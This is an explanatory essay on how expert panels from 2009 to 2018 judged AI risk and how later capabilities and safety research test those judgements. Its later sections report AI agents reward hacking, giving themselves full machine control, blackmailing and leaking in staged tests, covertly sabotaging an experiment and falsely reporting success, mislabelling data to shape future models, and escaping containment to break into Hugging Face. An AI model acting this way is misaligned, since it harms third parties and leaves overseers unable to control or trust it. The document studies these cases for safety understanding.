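The submissions also differed on what kind of problem control was. AAAI compared it to safety engineering for other machines. Andrew Critch of MIRI argued that a powerful system might find clever ways around its constraints, so researchers should test it as security experts test software, by trying to break it. A technology centre at the US Chamber of Commerce thought neither approach was necessary for "rogue AI", because it believed the fear depended on machines becoming sentient. Neither Yudkowsky and colleagues nor Russell and colleagues had relied on sentience in their arguments.

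### What had changed by 2015

Selman reported in 2015 that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers". He attributed this mainly to progress in machine perception, which older planning and reasoning methods could now build on. He also mentioned deep learning, data from large numbers of online workers, engineering teams like the one behind IBM's Watson, and unprecedented commercial interest. He expected combining existing techniques to be a "game changer".

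Everything on this list concerns what AI could do and how fast it was improving. Selman gave no new argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous. This suggests that experts felt reassured in 2009 largely because progress was slow, and became less so when it sped up.

Selman still saw "no consensus on what should be done". The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 could contain their experiments and ban some of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but could not easily restrict the underlying technology, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomy. He preferred built-in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that would "watch" it while it ran.

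Both 2009 chairs also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter accompanied the agenda of the same title by Russell and colleagues. It calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, though the agenda discusses superintelligence.

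The signatories included the deep-learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the founders of DeepMind, and four people who would soon join AI100's panel: Erik Brynjolfsson, Oren Etzioni, Kevin Leyton-Brown and David Parkes. After that, it was hard to claim that only outsiders wanted the subject studied. But people could sign in support of research without believing in a catastrophe. The year after he signed, Etzioni argued that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat.

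In October 2015 Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Horvitz published *Rise of Concerns About AI*, which comes closest to supplying the rationale missing in 2009. They doubted that an AI could set off an intelligence explosion by repeatedly redesigning itself, because the idea conflicted with what researchers understood about computational complexity, or how much computing a problem requires. They conceded that nobody had explored the question formally and that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

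The argument from complexity theory is serious but incomplete. The theory implies that some problems become extremely hard to solve as they grow, for people as well as machines, but it doesn't show that the limits for machines lie near human ability. The later evidence on self-improvement bears more directly on the argument's conclusion than the theory does.

Dietterich and Horvitz also described how AI could cause disaster without an intelligence explosion. Someone might give an autonomous system access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules, without careful oversight. Such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". They urged computer scientists to study loss of control by any route, even if they judged the risk very small and far off.

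"Rise of Concerns about AI" (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) gave priority to five nearer problems: software bugs, cyberattacks, AI systems that take instructions too literally, awkward handovers between people and machines, and economic disruption. Its example of excessive literalness was a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 miles an hour. The paper described many stories about out-of-control superintelligence as variations on this problem. If so, the near-term problem and the speculative one were much less distinct than the panels had suggested. Horvitz still used the older framing in a 2017 post by the Computing Community Consortium, where he described fears of superintelligence and loss of control as "echoing themes from age-old stories".

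### The White House's "same policies" argument

The White House staff also argued that, in the "near-to-medium term", the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. They thought the best way to prepare was to address existing security, privacy and safety risks while investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

A little algebra shows when this is valid. Suppose a policy costs *c*. It brings a benefit *b* whatever the truth about superintelligence, and an extra benefit *s* if the fears are justified. A government that rejects the fears should adopt the policy when *b* > *c*. One that accepts them should adopt it when *b* + *s* > *c*. If *s* is positive, they disagree only when

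*b* < *c* < *b* + *s*.

They disagree about policies that are worth adopting only as protection against superintelligence. The White House argument is valid if almost no available policy is of this kind. Better computer security is not, because *b* is already large, and neither is a measure that comes too early to help, because *s* is close to zero. A policy that speeds up AI can cause the opposite disagreement, since *s* may be negative.

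In 2016, even people worried about superintelligence seem largely not to have been seeking restrictions on AI. MIRI, one of the most worried organisations, called the White House report "very promising". Yudkowsky and colleagues had written in 2010 that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce, and the 2015 open letter called only for research.

Hibbard (2016) dissented in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, arguing that the White House had already made weak recommendations because it underestimated AI. White House staff recommended transparency for state and local systems that received federal money, whereas Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI. His proposal is only a partial counterexample, because transparency also helps to expose ordinary wrongdoing. Hibbard himself cited Volkswagen, which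 had used secret software to hide its cheating on emissions tests.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Such a ban would give up large benefits for little gain if fears of losing control are unfounded, but it might be worth almost any sacrifice if they are justified. The right policy therefore depends on whether those fears are justified, which is the question the White House hoped to avoid.

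The White House argument still works for some rules that apply only to the most capable models, but not for others. A duty to test whether a model helps criminals break into computers would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, so the argument covers it. The argument doesn't cover a costly duty to test whether a model would resist shutdown, which is much harder to justify without some fear of losing control.

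The staff may still have been right about 2016, since they limited their claim to the near-to-medium term, though they didn't say how long that was. Anyone reusing the argument ten years later would need to check whether it still holds for each policy.

The argument also depends on people noticing in time that the right policies have begun to differ. President Obama said in a 2016 interview with Wired that future generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". When White House staff asked researchers what the signs would be, they got three kinds of answer. Some would look for a system that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that cleaned a house as well as a person could. Others would look for one method that replaced several. Others still would look for a solution to a specific problem such as transfer learning, in which a system applies what it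 has learned to new tasks. People watching for different signs could easily disagree about whether the warning had come.

### The Commons committee and JASON

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) came out on 12 October, the same day as the White House report. The MPs agreed that AI was "narrow and specific", and quoted Margaret Boden, a member of the 2009 panel, who said machines could perform "specialised tricks". But they also quoted a warning by Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The MPs recommended a standing commission on AI to identify principles for governing it. The committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, said it was too soon for sector-wide regulations but vital to begin careful scrutiny (Business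 Insider, *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*).

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, was far more dismissive. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a report sponsored by the Department of Defense, it wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed". JASON attributed the fears to predictions about artificial general intelligence, a small research area that it thought deep learning might affect "only modestly". General-purpose models built with deep learning have since undermined that premise. JASON also quoted AI100's conclusion that AI was not an imminent threat to support its view, so its report adds less independent evidence than it first appears.

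JASON also introduced the 2015 open letter by naming Hawking and Musk among its signatories, but did not mention that Dietterich, Russell and Google's Peter Norvig, who all briefed JASON's study, had signed too. This omission made the concern seem to come from outside AI research more than it did.

The Department of Defense had asked JASON whether people could trust AI agents to perform correctly and could verify that they would. JASON answered that methods for doing so were "at present, immature". This is consistent with its dismissal of existential threats, because a system can be hard to verify but too weak to endanger everyone. But it means JASON's reassurance depended on AI remaining limited, since engineers did not yet know how to guarantee control.

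### The advice on verification

The best advice in the 2009 report was to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Russell and colleagues quoted this advice in 2015 and presented their own agenda as a continuation of such efforts. They left the panel's scepticism about large-scale loss of control out of the quotation but kept its scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

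Their agenda separated verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A proof about an AI system typically has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements". Even if the proof is correct, the system can do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are badly chosen. For example, if designers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to collect as much dirt as possible, when what they want is a clean floor, it may repeatedly empty its container and clean up the same dirt.

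Software engineers had already shown that verification could work for conventional programs. In 2009, the year of the panel's report, researchers published a mathematical check of seL4, the core of an operating system, against a formal specification. Learning systems are harder to verify because their behaviour depends on data and may change while they are in use. Innovate UK, a government agency, told the Commons committee that there were "no clear paths" to verifying autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time. JASON said that deep networks can have millions of adjustable values, so people have little intuition about how they will fail.

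Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, told the MPs that the field had focused on slightly better performance and treated interpreting its algorithms as secondary, but that this was changing. In June 2016 the press reported that Google DeepMind and Oxford researchers were working on a way to interrupt an AI system repeatedly without it learning to avoid the interruptions. The same month, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which discussed problems such as harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their objectives, and failures in conditions unlike those in training.

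Much of this work grew out of older research on software and learning, but the 2009 panel identified a useful subject before most of the field took it seriously.

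## The expectation that AI would stay specialised

In 2016 the AI100 panel believed that each application of AI needed years of research and "careful, unique construction", and it saw no sign of a "general purpose" AI. Looking back in December 2018, Grosz and Stone wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They warned against inferring one machine skill from another, such as assuming that technology able to drive a car should also be able to fold laundry, because the two jobs "require very different algorithms and capabilities".

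At the time, a team that wanted software to read X-rays had to train a network on many X-rays that doctors had labelled, and the finished network was useless for anything else. The panel noted that deep-learning algorithms "can be applied widely" to pattern-recognition problems, so the training method was already fairly general even though each system it produced was specialised.

Specialisation mattered for risk because a tool built for one job can do only a few kinds of harm. A program that reads X-rays can miss a tumour, but it can't write a fraudulent email. The makers of a specialised tool can think through most of its likely failures before they sell it, and anyone who wants a machine for a new harmful purpose needs specialists and time to build it. But specialisation limits the range of harms more than their size. Dietterich and Horvitz, for example, warned about simple systems with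 access to weapons.

### How one model came to do many tasks

The first step was to train on very broad text. A language model's developers don't need experts to label their data, because the next word in any passage is the right answer. They can use huge amounts of writing on almost every subject, and predicting all of it well takes many skills. For example, a model can better predict a travel guide if it has learned facts about cities, or a page of sums if it can add. OpenAI's GPT-1 was an early example in 2018. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts, this broad training gave it a large advantage over models that started from scratch, but developers then trained it further on labelled examples.

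The second step was to let people set tasks in ordinary language. With GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, a user could describe a task, add a few worked examples and get an answer without further training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers then trained models on mixtures of tasks phrased as instructions, so that they could follow instructions for tasks they had not seen. In one early experiment, this training made models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network) or fewer perform worse, and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 surprised researchers as well as the public. *Emergence* (2025) reports that some people had thought such abilities were a decade away or impossible.

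The third step was further training on problems with checkable answers. A model writes out an attempt at a mathematics problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. This is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. AI100's panel had noted that reinforcement learning had little practical success for decades, until deep learning gave it a "shot in the arm". Reinforcement learning works most easily where software can check the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up after developers released the first "reasoning" models in 2024, but its evidence came mainly from programming and mathematics.

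Building a leading model still takes years of research and careful construction. But developers do this work once, and other people can then use the model for new tasks by describing what they want.

The panel had expected practitioners to recognise the "inevitable limitations" of purely end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns every step from raw input to final answer, and to revive some older methods. Older methods have been useful, as in the mathematics results, but deep learning produced most of the increase in the range of tasks AI can do.

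### What the leading models can do

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced it, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent in November 2026. The newer model could use tools, which probably explains some of the gain. But in 2016 no single system could have seriously attempted an exam like this.

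General-purpose models have also become much better at practical work on computers. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of real-world tasks, rose from 20 percent in 2025 to 77.3 percent by April 2026. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from about 5 percent in 2024 to 66.3 percent in 2025, compared with 72.35 percent for people.

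The 2026 results in mathematics show the depth of AI reasoning more than its breadth. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong analysis by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, came in November 2026. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

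In October 2026 OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI supplied a second version for Lean, a program that checks proofs by strict logical rules. This partly bears out the 2016 panel's expectation about older methods, since the panel had listed theorem proving among the areas then losing attention.

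These results are harder to reconcile with another of AI100's expectations, that people were likely to concentrate on tasks that machines did less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". For mathematical reasoning, this was out of date four years before the report's horizon of 2030. The prediction about creative expression is harder to judge, because no program can mark a poem, and people may keep writing poems however well machines do it. Moshkovitz's comment is good evidence of invention in mathematics but weak evidence about art.

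AI's abilities are still uneven. Lynch lists telling the time, learning from video and planning over several steps among the weaknesses of current AI, and reports that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks such as folding clothes. So Grosz and Stone's laundry example has held up well, as has the panel's prediction that the cost of reliable machinery would limit home robots to narrow jobs. Grosz and Stone's general argument has held up less well, because translation and programming also seemed to need different algorithms, and the same model now does both.

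The specialisation premise probably still held in 2018, but it did not hold for the whole period the panel's report covers. This matters for safety because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model can do. Wei and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that researchers "likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks people could set such models. Testers who check for the dangers they have thought of may still miss abilities that nobody thought to test.

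### Gradual techniques and sudden abilities

AI100's panel also expected AI to advance gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", and thought this would help people adapt. This has mostly held for techniques. Reinforcement learning and neural networks were both decades old by 2016. The transformer is the most likely exception. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that it "made a huge difference" when it replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018, and that its advantage grows with scale. Even so, developers needed several years and far more computing power to find out how much it could do.

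Researchers disagree much more about whether abilities arrive suddenly. Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and small ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it from the trend in small models. On MMLU, a set of tests in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. In another test, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed this test even at its largest size, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general kind, later passed without the design changes they had suggested.

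Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of getting each digit of a sum right, and the answer has *L* digits. If the digits are independent, which is only roughly true, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. For a five-digit answer this gives:

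| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A model that gets steadily better at predicting single digits will seem to learn addition suddenly if researchers count only perfect answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures, neither of which gave partial credit. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with a measure that took into account the probability each model assigned to the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also gave GPT-3 models many more arithmetic questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums occasionally got them right.

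This explains a lot, but probably not everything. Wei and colleagues had already found smooth improvement underlying the jumps on six tasks, but pointed out that it didn't let them predict when a jump would come. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, review the later evidence and object to one of the partial-credit measures. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, that measure counts one small error, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also cite Du and colleagues, who trained models of three sizes and found sudden improvements on MMLU even with smooth measures.

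Some of the apparent jumps may also come from comparing too few models. Berti and colleagues cite a well-known result in which accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. There is no measurement between the last two sizes, so we can't tell how abrupt the change was. Sun and Wang compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. But pooling models from many developers could hide jumps that happen at different sizes in different families.

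Zhao and colleagues, in a 2026 study also in the review, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on simple tasks such as counting, changing only the random starting conditions. Near the critical size, some networks learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains just one large model could therefore see a sudden jump even if the odds of success had risen gradually.

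The smooth measures are more useful for forecasting because they can show progress before a model succeeds at anything. But all-or-nothing measures are often better indicators of potential harm, since a program for breaking into a computer may be useless when it is 90 percent correct and become dangerous once the last error is fixed.

Progress over time raises the same problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measured the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time people need for the same work. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses METR's 2026 update to estimate that it has grown about tenfold a year since 2024. Growth this fast can surprise forecasters even when it follows a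 smooth curve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who had guessed that the length would be 24 hours at the end of 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had already reached about 12 hours.

Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth measure, a programming test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

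Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, looked like another jump. It scored about 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. But Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was close to the old trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests, among other explanations, that Anthropic may have just caught up with its rivals or made an unusually large increase in training compute.

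There may be no exact answer to how big any of these jumps was. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no unit that, like the degree Celsius, always stands for the same amount. A five-point gain on a benchmark could be trivial or huge, depending on what new things the model can do.

AI100's panel qualified its claim by writing that "small improvements to techniques, computing power, or availability of data" could occasionally lead to "game-changing applications". It named the right factors, though the increases in computing power and data were enormous. The qualification was sensible, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because both steady progress and sudden change would fit it. The panel also thought that self-driving cars might arrive "so suddenly as to surprise the public".

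The forecast was weakest in assuming that people would adapt more easily if techniques improved gradually. How easily people adapt depends more on how quickly useful products reach them than on how quickly techniques improve. Lynch reports that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) reached 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Four out of five American high school and college students now use AI for schoolwork, but only half of the country's middle and high schools have a policy on it.

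## The expectation that machines would have no goals of their own

The panels made three separate judgements about machines acting against people's wishes. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". In 2016 the AI100 panel wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that this was unlikely to change in the near future. It also thought near-term systems were unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people".

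These judgements are easy to confuse. In his December 2016 slides, *100 Year Study on AI*, Horvitz quoted the statement about goals under the heading "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'", straight after the finding that AI was no imminent threat. But any one of them can be wrong while the others are right. People can lose control of a program that has no lasting goals, as happens when a computer virus spreads further than its maker intended. A system could also pursue one goal for years while its owners remained able to stop it, and it could hurt someone without making anything that could be called a choice.

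### How a language model becomes an agent

The software that turns a language model into an agent is often called a harness. It gives the model instructions, a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The model writes its reasoning and then a command. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or reaches its output limit.

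The agent's goal comes from its instructions, and the growing text serves as its memory. Both normally disappear when the run ends, unless the agent has saved notes where a later agent can find them. During the run, though, the agent can be very persistent. If a command fails, the model reads the error message and tries something else, because its training rewarded finishing tasks. A developer can also start thousands of runs at once, or let one agent give work to others.

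### How training can produce unintended goals

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, but the score only approximates what developers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. An example from 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner that picks up the same dirt twice, was imaginary, but developers have since seen many real cases.

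In an August 2026 report on a break-in by its own agents the month before, OpenAI described several cases in which agents were rewarded after getting around the limits of a task. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, reached the original program and copied it exactly, and the scoring system rewarded the copy. Another agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent searched its computer, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time on it, and was also rewarded.

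Each reward made similar behaviour a little more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model mainly responsible for the break-in. Its agents had also learned to leave messages for one another in shared systems, which OpenAI thinks happened because they had been trained to work together through an official tool. The agents developed general habits that no engineer had chosen as motives, such as cheating when a task looked impossible and seeking help from other agents. They then used these habits to pursue the particular goal in their instructions.

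This explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI reached it afterwards by reviewing written reasoning and results from millions of runs. The review shows that the habits grew during training, but not how much any of the rewarded examples contributed to the later attack.

### Experiments in fictional companies

Researchers had staged tests for this sort of behaviour before the break-in. In 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported on 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an email agent at a fictional company that could send messages without approval. It learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it later that day and was having an affair. In the main version, its instructions also told it to promote American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. Nobody told it to threaten anyone. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times for each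 model and counted how often the model tried to blackmail the executive.

Another version removed the conflict over goals and described the replacement as a better model with the same priorities. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Blackmail rate with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement | Blackmail rate with the threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
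| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

GPT-4.1 attempted blackmail only when it had an assigned goal to protect, while Claude Opus 4 did so almost as often without an assigned goal as with one. No model attempted blackmail in control runs with neither a threat nor a conflict. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent.

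In a separate scenario, Anthropic assured the models that nobody would replace them. A supposed rival company that shared their assigned goal then asked for confidential documents. Every model leaked them, at rates from 4 to 100 percent, so models could act against their employer even when they were not threatened. Anthropic could not tell how much the blackmail reflected a preference for survival rather than bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

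Anthropic designed the scenarios to bring out misconduct. It kept rewriting the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more often, and it closed off honest alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do this at work, and at the time Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was a test. The model tried blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was playing along with an obvious exercise. But what a model writes about its situation doesn't always reflect how it produces its answer.

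Newer models do much better in these scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) and other reports from Anthropic describe substantial progress in training the behaviour out of Claude. *From 8B to Frontier*, a study of 22 models from nine developers, found that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have greatly reduced it in their latest models. But a commenter on that study warns that those models are very good at telling a test from real use, which makes their good results harder to interpret.

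*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for different failures. In one scenario, a research agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment that would alter a model, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced the crucial data with zeros, which left the model unchanged, and reported that the experiment had succeeded. It admitted the switch only when the project leader asked direct questions. The other eleven models produced one covert act in 220 runs, although many interfered openly. Secret sabotage was therefore mostly limited to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs.

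A simpler experiment in the same study is more informative about goals. Models had to judge whether another AI system had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the system had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Lynch and colleagues varied what they told the models about how developers would use the labels. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 percent of the time when told that developers would use non-compliant examples to discourage such behaviour in future models, and 3.3 percent of the time when told that they would instead discourage the behaviour labelled compliant.

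The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, so the difference came from the stated effect on future models. Nobody had given Claude a goal concerning future models. The study gives figures for four models from other developers, which mislabelled between 1 and 14 percent of cases under the first prompt. The comparison was not fair, because every transcript showed a Claude model refusing over an issue that Claude models tend to treat as important. Clearer instructions also helped a great deal. With a stricter definition of compliance, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2 percent of the time.

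### The comparison with research on ape language

Some of the sharpest criticism of this field comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government safety body. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. In the best-known project, the psychologist Herbert Terrace eventually concluded that the chimpanzee Nim had mostly been copying its teachers' signs.

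The criticism partly fits the blackmail study. Its most striking results are transcripts that read like a thriller, and Anthropic had repeatedly adjusted the scenario. Anthropic also wrote that models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", but counting blackmail emails cannot establish intent. A model trained on many stories about threatened machines might just be continuing the scenario the way those stories usually go.

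But the study had control conditions and 100 runs for each model, so it did not rest on anecdotes. The labelling experiment answers more of the criticism, because it measures how behaviour changes with a stated consequence and requires no claim about what a model feels or intends. Lynch and colleagues concede that the scenarios were contrived. They also caution that they searched deliberately for failures, often using details tailored to particular models, so a low failure rate may only mean that they didn't find the details that would make a model fail.

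Whether "intent" is the right word also matters less than it seems. A company whose agent has sabotaged an experiment needs to know when the agent will do it again, and tests can help to answer that without settling what goes on in its mind. The tests could not show whether agents would behave like this when nobody had written a scenario to tempt them, but in July 2026 some agents did.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

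OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to keep tens of thousands of agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

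The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scoring system would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring system worked. According to METR, OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

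One agent organised much of the research into cheating, and others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the group information. Of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A few held back, and in the LessWrong discussion of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader asked for public recognition of an agent that had called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it.

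Agents also falsified small parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those METR examined. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's live systems, gained access to credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

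Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among its main takeaways that people at OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity in its internal systems. It stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created in those systems. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model.

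METR's investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the published account. The seven questions METR and OpenAI agreed on did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and there was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of it. METR disclosed all this, but one critic on LessWrong argued that nobody should call such a report independent. The central facts are still well supported, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion separately, and credentials it had already replaced matched ones that OpenAI found among its agents' files.

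The incident partly weakens the complaint that the scenarios are contrived, since nobody had written a story for these agents or threatened to replace them. But a hacking test with safeguards off is an unusual setting, and the impossible tasks made it more so. OpenAI found that the 22 percent of tasks no model had ever solved accounted for 93 percent of those discussed on the message board. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and software used in the company's public products.

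Smaller escapes have happened elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents have also broken out of test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### How the three calls have held up

The 2009 doubt about large-scale loss of control has held up so far, but a small-scale loss has occurred. For several days in July 2026, agents operated outside the environment that OpenAI had built to contain them, and nobody corrected them because nobody in charge knew what they were doing. The loss could be called temporary, since OpenAI could arguably have stopped the agents at any time and did so once it understood the situation. But being able to stop them gave little protection while OpenAI didn't know it needed to.

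The damage was also far smaller than the catastrophes the 2009 panel had considered. The panel's judgement holds up only because of the words "large-scale", but in reassuring the public, the panel gave no hint that smaller losses might come first. Its advice to study complex systems to "minimize unexpected outcomes" has held up better.

AI100's judgement about goals is harder to grade because "self-sustaining" can mean at least two things. If it means that a machine sets its own goal and keeps it from one task to the next, the agents in July did not qualify. Their aim came from a test, and activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended. If it means that a goal can survive without people's support, they came closer, because the agent that started the message board passed its work to another with a larger budget, and newcomers took up the project as they arrived. Nobody had assigned the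 Claude models that chose false labels the aim of protecting the values of future models, but they showed it in single answers, not over weeks or months.

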